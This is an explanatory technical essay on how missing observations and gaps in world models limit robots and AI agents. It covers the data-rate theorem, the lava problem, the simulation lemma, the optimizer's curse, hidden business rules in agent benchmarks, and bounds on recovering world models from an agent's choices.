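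Only the growth rate falls in proportion to the information withheld, though, and the gambler's money falls by more. Over ten bets, perfect tips turn $1 into $1,024. Tips that are right 90% of the time typically turn it into about $40, and tips that are right 75% of the time into less than $4. The 90% tips carry 47% fewer bits than the perfect ones but typically leave the gambler with 96% less money.

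Kelly also describes when the result fails. If the bookmaker takes a cut, the relation between bits and growth is less direct. And if the gambler's wife allows them to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest the winnings, they maximize their average winnings by putting the whole dollar on the more likely team. This wins an average of $q - p$ dollars a week, which is 20 cents for a 60% tip and a dollar for a perfect one. As with the room-picking robot, the 60% tip gives 20% of the benefit of a perfect one with 3% of the information. The exact match between bits and results holds only if the payoff compounds and the gambler can adjust the stake freely.

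### A cliff: the data-rate theorem

In some tasks, errors grow by themselves unless the agent keeps correcting them. Suppose the robot is reversing with a tea trolley in tow. If the trolley is slightly out of line, backing up pushes it further out. Let $x_n$ be how far out of line it is at step $n$, in centimetres, and suppose

$$x_{n+1} = a x_n + z_n - u_n,$$

where $a$ is the factor by which an error grows in one step, $z_n$ is a random disturbance and $u_n$ is the robot's correction. A sensor on the trolley can send only one of $M$ different messages per step.

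The *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum information needed to keep such a system under control. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) settle the case of a single growing error in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*. The sensor must be able to send more than $a$ distinct messages at each step, which takes more than $\log_2 a$ bits. With fewer than $a$ messages, no control scheme works.

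A simple scheme shows how to get by with just enough. Suppose the disturbance is never more than $B$ and the robot knows that the trolley is within $C$ of the line. The sensor divides this range into $M$ equal parts and reports which one the trolley is in. The robot steers as if the trolley were in the middle of that part, so it is wrong by at most $C/M$. By the next step this has grown to $aC/M$, and the disturbance adds up to $B$. If $M$ is greater than $a$, the range settles at

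$$C = \frac{B}{1 - a/M}.$$

The table uses $a = 2.5$ and $B = 1$ cm.

| Messages per step | Bits per step | Error that the robot can guarantee not to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 1.58 | 6.0 cm |
| 4 | 2 | 2.7 cm |
| 8 | 3 | 1.5 cm |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.0 cm |

Going from three bits to two costs the robot 1.2 cm. Going from two to one costs it control of the trolley.

Kostina and colleagues prove by counting that no cleverer scheme can avoid this. Suppose the robot knows all the disturbances in advance. After $n$ steps, it has received one of at most $M^n$ sequences of messages, so its corrections can add up to at most $M^n$ different totals. The initial uncertainty about the trolley's position has grown by a factor of $a^n$. The probability that the trolley ends up within any fixed distance of the line is therefore at most a constant times $(M/a)^n$, which shrinks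 to zero if $M$ is smaller than $a$.

How sharply accuracy appears to drop depends on the number of steps tested. With two messages per step, the robot's uncertainty grows by a quarter each time. Ignoring disturbances, an initial uncertainty of 1 cm becomes 9 cm after 10 steps and about 8 metres after 30. A ten-step test might therefore show only a moderate loss of accuracy.

When disturbances have no upper limit, the scheme above eventually fails because one large jolt puts the trolley outside the range the robot is tracking. Kostina and colleagues handle this without extra messages. On a fixed schedule, the sensor uses its message to report whether the trolley is still inside the expected range. If it isn't, the robot stops correcting and widens the range until it finds the trolley again. The robot has to remember what it has received, because the same bit can mean "left of the line" at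 one step and "out of range" at another.

A constant delay in the sensor's messages makes the robot's errors larger but doesn't change the minimum number of messages needed to keep them bounded. The robot can also miss some messages. If an error grows by a factor of 1.5 per step and each message is one bit, Kostina and colleagues' condition is $2^f > 1.5$, where $f$ is the fraction of steps with a message. The robot can therefore miss about four messages in ten, provided the gaps are spread evenly enough.

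Knowing more about the starting position can also make up for a poorer sensor. In one unusual example without disturbances, the controller knows that the starting position is in the Cantor set, which is what remains of an interval after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The sensor then only has to report which of the two outer thirds the state is in. This takes one bit per step and is enough for a growth factor of 2.9, which would normally require three possible messages per step, not two.

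*Linear Coding of LTI Sources Over Vector Gaussian Channels* (2026) explains that, for a system with several variables, the minimum information rate needed for stability is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors greater than 1. Variables that settle down by themselves add nothing to this minimum, so a controller can keep the system stable without observing them. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) extends this kind of limit from messages to sensors. If the observations provide information about the growing errors more slowly than those errors expand, no controller can keep the system within bounds, however much computing power it has.

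Above the minimum, extra bits reduce the error. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (Kostina and Hassibi, 2016) derives a lower bound on the rate an agent needs to keep its average cost below a given level. *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) extends such bounds to nonlinear systems. It notes that even for linear systems with bell-curve noise, nobody knows whether the lower bound can be achieved exactly. The rate needed by the best known schemes exceeds the bound by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of variables.

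### Plans of many steps: the lava problem

Longer plans add another complication, because an agent can sometimes use its actions to reduce its uncertainty without observing anything. The lava problem, a standard toy example, shows this well. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) use it in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*. Five cells stand in a row:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
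| blank | blank | goal | blank | lava |

The robot starts in one of the first four cells, each equally likely, and moves left or right. Moving left from cell 1 leaves it in place. Once it enters the goal or the lava, it stays there. Over five time steps, counting the start as the first, it earns 1 for each step at the goal, 0 for each step in the lava and 0.1 for each step anywhere else.

The best blind plan is to go left, then right, then right again. It reaches the goal from every starting cell:

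| Start | Cells with the blind plan | Reward | Cells with perfect sight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2.3 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2.3 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5.0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4.1 | 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4.1 |
| Average | | 3.425 | | 4.1 |

Removing all of the robot's sight, which would have given it two bits of information about its starting cell, reduces its reward by 16% but does not make it less reliable. This is mainly because its first move, to the left, leaves it either in cell 1 or at the goal, and moving right is safe from both.

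A poor sensor is no better than none here. Suppose the sensor reports the correct cell with probability $c$ and otherwise one of the other four cells at random, so that $c = 0.2$ is pure noise. Going right first gains 0.9 if the robot is in cell 1 and 1.8 if it is in cell 2, but loses 4.0 if it is in cell 4. The robot should therefore stick to the blind plan, whatever the sensor reports, until $c$ exceeds about 0.30. Even at $c = 0.5$, the sensor adds only 0.17, compared with 0.675 for perfect sight.

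In the next example, lava replaces the blank cell 1, and the robot starts in cell 2 or cell 4 with equal probability. A sighted robot goes straight to the goal and earns 4.1, as before. A blind robot has to guess. If it guesses correctly, it also earns 4.1. If it guesses wrong, it ends up in the lava, earning 0.1 for its first step and nothing afterwards. Each outcome happens half the time, so the blind robot earns 2.1 on average.

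The blind robot lacks only one bit of information in this version, compared with two in the original, but its loss is about three times as large (2.0 instead of 0.675). It has no safe move that would narrow down its position. It is also undecided, so even a slightly informative sensor would help straight away.

### An upper limit from the sensor and the best blind plan

Majumdar and colleagues turn this contrast into a general bound. They ask how well *any* policy could do with a given sensor, whether someone writes it by hand or trains a large neural network. Their answer uses two numbers. One is the reward of the best blind plan, $q$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is the number of bits, $I$, that an observation gives about the state. For a single decision, the expected reward can't exceed the largest $p$ that satisfies

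$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le I.$$

The left-hand side measures the difference between a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ and one that lands heads with probability $q$. It is zero when $p = q$.

We can see why this works by comparing the real world with an imaginary one in which the sensor's readings have the same overall frequencies but no connection to the actual state. The readings are useless in the imaginary world, so no policy can earn more than $q$ there. The real world differs from the imaginary one by exactly $I$ bits, on the same measure of difference. Passing the readings through a policy and scoring the result can't increase that difference, so the reward in the real world can't be too far above $q$.

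If the best blind plan succeeds half the time and the sensor gives 0.19 bits, the limit on success is 75%, which the room-picking robot reaches with its 75% microphone. With the same sensor, the limit is only 28% if the best blind plan succeeds 10% of the time. If the blind plan succeeds 90% of the time, the formula doesn't rule out perfect results. So the number of bits a robot needs depends on how often it would succeed without the sensor.

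The limit doesn't account for whether the bits are useful for the task. For the fine sensor in the earlier example of the customer who might be out, the formula gives a limit of about 0.84, although the robot does no better with that sensor than the 3/8 it achieves blind. So although the limit can show that a restriction must hurt performance, it can't show that a restriction is harmless.

For plans with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues apply the same idea starting from the last step and working backwards. In the original lava problem with a sensor that returns pure noise, their method gives a limit of 3.5, close to the true value of 3.425.

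They also test it on less artificial tasks. In one simulation, a robot moves sideways to catch a falling ball. The ball is as likely to drift left as right, so no plan works well without sensing. With a noiseless sensor, an ordinary controller performs better than the theoretical limit for the noise levels they label 1 and above. This proves that noise at those levels must reduce performance, whatever software the robot runs.

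In another simulation, a robot has to choose one of ten paths past six randomly placed obstacles, using a sensor that measures distances along a number of rays. With 50 rays, a trained neural network chose a safe path about 86% of the time. With 5 rays, the calculated upper limit for any policy was 79% (at 95% confidence). Removing nine tenths of the rays therefore lowers the success rate by at least 7 percentage points. The real loss could be larger, because a policy with 5 rays may not be able to reach 79%.

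### Partial information also makes planning harder

All these results assume the agent finds the best plan for the information it has. Withholding observations can make that plan much harder to find, which adds a second loss for any planner with limited computing power.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares planning with full and partial observability. If the agent always observes the state, a computer can find the best policy in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With partial observability, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Computer scientists consider a fast method for PSPACE-complete problems even less likely than one for NP-complete problems.

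For a planner that tries every possible plan, a little information can be much harder to use than none. In the lava problem with perfect sight, the planner can work backwards from the end, comparing two actions for each of five cells at each of five steps. An agent with an unreliable sensor may have to act differently for each history of readings. If it takes five actions and receives one of five possible readings between consecutive actions, a complete plan specifies 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 choices, so there are $2^{781}$ possible plans, a number with 236 digits. An agent that receives no readings has only $2^5 = 32$ possible plans.

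Solvers don't go through every plan, and the lava problem takes about 20 seconds on a computer, according to Majumdar and colleagues. The hardness result concerns the worst cases, and many practical problems have structure that makes them easier. Still, finding a plan that is merely close to the best can also be hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a plan within a constant factor of the best, or within a constant amount of it, unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. The problem also remains hard when the policy must be small. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is complete for PP, a class of problems between NP and PSPACE.

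## How do gaps in a world model turn into failed plans?

In the lava and trolley tasks, the robot knew what its actions would do and lacked only a clear view of its situation. A robot that sees perfectly can still have a wrong or incomplete world model. It may then choose a bad plan and expect it to succeed.

### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* gives an upper bound on the harm a small error in the world model can do. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on efficient exploration. It uses a *discount factor*, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, instead of a fixed horizon. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the agent in effect looks about ten steps ahead. In general, this *effective horizon* is $1/(1-\gamma)$.

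Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which all lie between 0 and 1, but its world model $\hat{T}$ differs slightly from the true $T$. The model's error for a state and action is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of each next state. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest such error. If driving into the hall works 90% of the time but the model gives it a probability of 89.5%, the probabilities for the hall and the kitchen are each off by 0.005, so the error for that state and action is 0.01.

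Let $V(s)$ be the true value of following some policy from state $s$, $\hat{V}(s)$ the value that the model predicts, and $D$ the largest gap between them in any state. The immediate reward is the same in both, so only the future differs:

$$V(s) - \hat{V}(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(T - \hat{T}\big)V(s') + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat{T}\,\big(V(s') - \hat{V}(s')\big).$$

In the left-hand sum, the model has at most $\epsilon/2$ of the probability in the wrong place, because whatever it takes from some states it has to add to others. Moving that probability from the worst state to the best changes the future by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ per unit. The right-hand sum is an average of gaps that are each at most $D$. Therefore

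$$D \le \frac{\gamma\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \le \frac{\gamma\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The agent picks the policy with the highest predicted value. The predicted value may be up to $D$ too high for that policy and up to $D$ too low for the policy that is actually best, so the agent's regret is at most $2D$.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent misjudges a policy's value by at most 0.45 out of a possible 10. With the same model and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit on this error is 49.5 out of 100, so the agent could lose up to 99 of the 100, and the lemma guarantees almost nothing. The limit grows with the square of the effective horizon because a longer plan contains more predictions that can go wrong, and each error can affect more later rewards.

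This is a worst case, and the lemma also overstates it. It adds another $\epsilon/2$ of misplaced probability at every step, which in this example would come to more than 100% after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead follow the probability on which the model and the world still agree. At least $(1-\epsilon/2)^t$ of it remains after $t$ steps, which leads to

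$$D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)}.$$

The table shows both limits for $\epsilon = 0.01$.

| Discount factor | Highest possible total reward | Limit from the simulation lemma | Limit from Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

Lobel and Parr's limit is the tightest possible, because they give an example that reaches it. The agent is in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but its model includes a 0.5% chance per step of falling into a state that gives no reward forever. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the model predicts a total discounted reward of 66.9 instead of 100. However, the agent has no choice to make in this example, so the error doesn't reduce the reward it receives.

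The worst-case loss is roughly proportional to the model's error when that error is very small, but it levels off as the error grows. At $\gamma = 0.99$, doubling $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the worst-case loss from 33.1 to 49.7. The actual loss can be anywhere between zero and the worst case, and a robot that is wrong about the cellar floor loses nothing if it never goes there.

The lemma is most useful when a model is slightly wrong everywhere, but a missing rule usually makes the model very wrong in a few situations. The robot's model predicted that its drive out of the wet kitchen would work 90% of the time, but it worked only 50% of the time. That is an error of 0.8 for that one action. At $\gamma = 0.9$, even the tighter limit then allows the robot to misjudge a policy's value by 7.8 out of 10.

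### How searching for the best plan makes errors worse

A model's errors don't cancel out in planning, even if they are random. A planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted value, and that value can be high either because the plan is good or because the model overrates it.

Suppose the robot knows from experience that its usual route takes 10 minutes. Its model also includes some untried shortcuts, each of which would really take 11 minutes. The robot's estimate for each shortcut is right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 2 minutes.

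| Number of shortcuts | Average estimate for the best-looking one | Chance that the robot takes it | Average real journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 minutes | 31% | 10.3 minutes |
| 3 | 9.3 minutes | 67% | 10.7 minutes |
| 10 | 7.9 minutes | 97.5% | 11.0 minutes |
| 100 | 6.0 minutes | almost 100% | 11.0 minutes |

As the robot considers more shortcuts, the estimated time for its chosen route falls, but its actual journeys take longer on average. An ideal planner would avoid this by treating a surprisingly good estimate as partly luck and adjusting it towards the time that shortcuts usually take. To do this, it has to know how unreliable its estimates are.

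*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation results confirms that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. The robot, for example, would rarely choose shortcuts that took an hour.

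*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that optimization can exploit the errors of even a highly accurate model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reviewed research papers that used models to evaluate decision policies, and found that 47% cited the model's predictive accuracy to support their results. It shows that neither predictive accuracy nor a check with a second model trained on separate data can rule out spurious gains. It is safer to check the policy against real outcomes that the optimizer didn't use.

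In reinforcement learning, researchers call the same problem *model exploitation*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks two policies in the wrong order. If an agent can adjust the probabilities of its actions freely, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all equally. This is true even among policies that are close to the best. However, the theorem counts even tiny differences in value, and it doesn't show that a planner will pick a wrongly ranked policy.

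### Experiments on model exploitation

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often planners do so. They used published world models that predict a compressed form of what an agent's camera will see. In one task, called Wall, a simulated agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. Tian and colleagues ran the resulting plan in the simulator after every round.

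The plan solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, but only 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the model predicted that the plan would end closer and closer to the goal. After 30 rounds, the plan failed on 52% of the problems it had solved in some earlier round.

Longer searches caused seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner to lose between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%.

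Some of the failing plans used more extreme actions than any in the training data. Ruling out those actions reduced the share of lost problems on Wall only from 52% to 37%. The agent's predicted distance from the goal was also little better than chance at separating plans that worked from plans that didn't.

Tian and colleagues added a small network that estimates what movement would lead from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. The bad plans on this task depended on flaws in the training data, where the recorded positions disagreed with the images. Correcting the positions and training the model further gave 82% success.

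Other recent experiments found less exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a simulated navigation task. All of them overestimated their rewards by similar amounts, between 2.05 and 2.19 when planning ten steps ahead. The paper found no evidence that its own method, which uses gradients to improve plans, exploited the model more than random sampling did. Much of the overestimation probably came from the deliberately high estimate of long-run value that all the planners used.

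In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual rewards were close when the agent had to swing a jointed pendulum upright. The paper suggests this is because the agent planned only a few steps ahead and replanned after every step. New observations can then correct an error before the agent has acted on it for long, but they don't always correct it enough. When Tian and colleagues let an agent replan while moving a cube with a robot arm, their additional check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

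These results make it hard to judge a world model without planning with it. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model and found that the one with the lowest error in predicting the next step was the worst for reaching distant goals. One possible reason is that a more accurate model makes some actions look clearly better, so the planner commits to extreme ones. But the versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, and three versions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

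One remedy is to collect data in the situations the planner is likely to choose. *SAFER* (2026), a method for self-driving cars, stages the failures a planner would otherwise run into, has an expert label them, and keeps updating the model on the situations the planner reaches.

### Gaps the agent knows about

An agent can do much better if it knows where its model is unreliable. Suppose the robot has to cross wet tiles beside a vase, and 10% of such floors are slippery. If it drives fast on a slippery floor, it breaks the vase, for a reward of −50. Driving slowly adds two minutes, for a reward of −2. The robot can also test its brakes first, for a reward of −0.5, and slow down only if the floor is slippery.

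| What the robot knows | What it does | Reward it expects | Average actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about slippery floors | Drives fast | 0 | −5 |
| Floors may be slippery | Drives slowly | −2 | −2 |
| Floors may be slippery, and braking shows whether they are | Tests its brakes | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The two better-informed robots do better because their models include the possibility that the floor is slippery, even though neither knows whether this particular floor is. The ignorant robot can't learn of this possibility through Bayes' theorem, since a possibility with zero probability keeps zero probability whatever the robot observes. An unknown gap like this violates the assumption in Good's theorem that the agent's prior and world model are right.

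The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues have developed a way to hedge against known gaps in a model. Their *incomplete domain models* list what each action requires and what it changes, and designers can mark some of these entries as merely possible. With $K$ such entries, $2^K$ complete models might be correct. A plan's *robustness* is the share of those models in which it works, weighted by their probabilities if the designers know them.

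Suppose the robot's designers aren't sure whether wet tiles make it spill the tea, or whether it needs a free gripper to open the study door. That gives four possible models. Carrying the tray straight across the tiles and through the door works in one of them. Avoiding the tiles but still holding the tray while opening the door works in two. Avoiding the tiles and putting the tray down before opening the door works in all four, so the robot can choose this plan without finding out which model is correct. This method protects only against gaps that the designers have marked in the model.

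An agent can also investigate the gaps in its model. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two options 100 times. Its past data cover only one of them, which pays out half the time. The agent trains several models on these data. Their predictions roughly agree for the familiar option but differ about ten times as much for the other, so the agent can tell which option it knows less about.

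A cautious agent that subtracts a large enough penalty for uncertainty always picks the familiar option. An agent that maximizes its average result across all the models tries the unfamiliar option for a while, then sticks with whichever is better. If the unfamiliar option pays out 20% of the time, the agent loses an average of three payouts over ten tries. If it pays out 80% of the time and ten tries are enough to discover this, the agent gains 30 payouts. Trying the unfamiliar option is less attractive when one try can do permanent damage, as when an agent knocks over a vase to find out whether it is fragile.

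### Side effects of ignorance

A plan can also achieve its goal but cause harm the agent didn't know about. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because it doesn't slow down for puddles. If the car's only aim is a short and safe journey, driving fast through a puddle is optimal. The paper also mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it kept cleaning.

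The car in the puddle example lacks knowledge of what people dislike, so it might predict the splash perfectly and still have no reason to avoid it. In other cases, the agent lacks knowledge of how the world works. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls standing in the road because they lacked the information that edging forward would make the birds move. Engineers later added it.

Saisubramanian and colleagues explain that designers miss side effects because it is hard to foresee them all, people's preferences differ, and a system may be used in places unlike those where it was tested. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked up the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia.

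One proposed remedy is to let the agent learn about side effects from feedback and then do its main task slightly less well to avoid them. For example, the tea robot's owner might let it take up to two extra minutes to go around a rug that it would otherwise dirty. This remedy doesn't suit dangerous side effects, because the agent still puts its task first. It also can't remove a side effect that every available plan would cause.

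### Language-model agents and hidden rules

Office software is a good test of how agents handle unknown rules, because one change to a database can trigger others that the user doesn't see. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automated workflows. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. The first assignment puts the employee over a limit of three items, so a workflow lowers their security clearance. Another workflow then takes away any equipment that requires the higher clearance. The agent sees only that its own actions succeeded.

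Gupta and colleagues tested four language models that were among the best at the time. With only the software's ordinary responses, the models completed 22% to 38% of 50 tasks, but only 2% to 8% without breaking a constraint. When they could see a log of every change to the database, they completed 32% to 58% of the tasks, and 14% to 30% without breaking a constraint. The log didn't include the rules behind the changes, so the models still had to work those out.

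In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent does learn the rules. Their system, E-Ledger, surrounds a language model with several software layers. One stores hidden rules, another tracks the current state of the database, and a third checks each proposed action against company policy before allowing it.

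The system learns hidden rules by looking for unexplained changes in practice runs, guessing what caused them, and testing each guess in a fresh copy of the environment. In one case, its first guess was that the software raised the recorded cost of equipment priced above $10,000. Tests with cheaper items showed that the software changed the cost whenever someone created a new record, regardless of price.

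Gao and colleagues then removed one layer at a time and ran the system on 20 new tasks, using the language model GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Version | Tasks completed | Runs without a policy violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80% | 95% | 75% |
| Without the hidden rules | 55% | 85% | 40% |
| Without tracking the current state | 75% | 90% | 65% |
| Without the policy check | 80% | 90% | 70% |

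Removing the hidden rules did by far the most damage. Safe completions fell from 15 of the 20 tasks to 8, while removing either of the other layers reduced the total by only one or two, which could be chance. The hidden-rule layer in this version contained just 15 facts, which covered a tiny part of a system with thousands of rules, so the damage clearly came from how relevant those facts were to the tasks.

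Knowing company policy didn't make up for not knowing the hidden rules, because the policy check can only judge an action by the state the agent believes the database is in. Wrong guesses about the rules also caused problems, with some too broad and others too narrow. When the system stored its guesses without testing them, it still completed 80% of the tasks, but the share of runs without a violation fell from 95% to 85%.

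### Planning less far ahead

An agent with a poor model may do better by ignoring the distant future, because the model's errors build up over a long plan. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that planning less far ahead can improve the agent's long-run results as well as save computing time.

They let the agent plan with a discount factor $\gamma$ that is lower than the one used to judge it, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. If the agent estimates its world model from $n$ samples of each action in each state and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its regret is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

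$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be best under some world model. The left-hand term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The right-hand term is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks as the agent gets more data.

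An agent with $\gamma = 0$ considers only its next reward, so a wrong world model can't lead it to a bad plan. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could be optimal, and the agent is more likely to pick one that only fits the quirks of its data. With ten states and two actions, the number of potentially optimal policies grows from one to at least 256.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size, judging the agent with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$. The best discount factor for planning averaged less than 0.65 for every amount of data they tried. A factor of 0.65 corresponds to an effective horizon of about three steps, compared with 100 for 0.99. The best factor rose as the agent got more data.

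*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a horizon from the error in the model. Suppose we accept some wrongly ranked policies, but never a pair where the model prefers one by more than 1 unit of reward and the other is really better by more than 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the longest effective horizon that guarantees this is

$$H = 1 + \sqrt{2/\epsilon}.$$

The agent can plan about 5 steps ahead when $\epsilon = 0.1$, about 15 when $\epsilon = 0.01$, and about 46 when $\epsilon = 0.001$. A model that is ten times more accurate therefore lets the agent plan only about three times as far ahead.

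The best horizon may also differ between situations. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had an agent learn how quickly its errors build up around each state and set its horizon accordingly, which made learning more efficient. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. When the agent planned 20 steps ahead instead of its usual six, its results fell by between 8.8% and 85.8% on three of them.

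Ni and colleagues found an exception. An agent that stops predicting after a few steps usually adds an estimate of all later rewards, and this estimate can be even less reliable than the world model. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate has a weight of 95% if the agent stops after five steps and 13% if it stops after 200. Their agent often planned 64 to 512 steps ahead and achieved the best results so far on 7 of 33 standard datasets. Versions with short horizons failed because they greatly overestimated future rewards.

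The agent trained several world models and ended each imagined run when their predictions differed too much, so it planned far ahead only where the models made similar predictions. This protects it from gaps that make the models disagree. If all the models lack the same rule, they may make the same wrong prediction, and the agent will keep planning.

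## Does a capable planner need a complete world model?

A gap in an agent's world model can ruin a plan only if the task involves what is missing. How much an agent needs to know therefore depends on how many different goals it has to achieve. According to a 2025 theorem, an agent that does well at a wide enough range of goals must have an accurate model of everything those goals involve.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

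In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that always observes the state and can accept many goals. The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a fixed sequence of these sub-goals, or gives the agent a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. A single sub-goal may take many actions to achieve.

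The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its *shortfall*, $\delta$, is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls below the best possible chance. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 50% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ achieves it at least 45% of the time.

Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with an error of at most

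$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

provided the agent's shortfall is no more than $\delta$ on every goal of depth up to $n$. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.07 if it can handle goals of depth 101.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the tea robot skids 30% of the time when it drives fast over some wet tiles, and we want to find this out from its behaviour. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

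- beep, then cross the tiles ten times and skid at most $r$ times
- flash its light, then cross the tiles ten times and skid more than $r$ times.

The robot's first action commits it to one of the two, so it reveals which outcome the robot treats as likelier.

| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ skids | Chance of more than $r$ skids | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Flash |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Flash |
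| 3 | 65% | 35% | Beep |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Beep |

As we raise $r$, an ideal robot switches from flashing to beeping at $r = 3$, which gives an estimate of 3/10. A robot with a shortfall of at most 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because choosing the worse bet on either side of it would exceed that limit. A robot with a shortfall of up to 0.5 could switch anywhere between 2 and 4, so we could infer only that the probability is roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

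Each crossing adds two sub-goals (getting to the tiles, and the outcome) and the first action adds one, so ten crossings make a goal of depth 21. More crossings give a more precise estimate. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on all goals of depth up to 1,001 would reveal a probability of 0.5 to within 0.07.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth $n$.

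### What the theorem implies about missing knowledge

The theorem also implies that an agent whose behaviour doesn't encode a transition accurately must do badly at some goal that depends on it. Suppose the robot skids on half its crossings but acts as if the probability were 70%. We ask it to bet on whether it will skid more than 30 times in 50 crossings. It bets that it will and expects to win 92% of the time. That bet actually wins 6% of the time, while the opposite bet would win 94% of the time.

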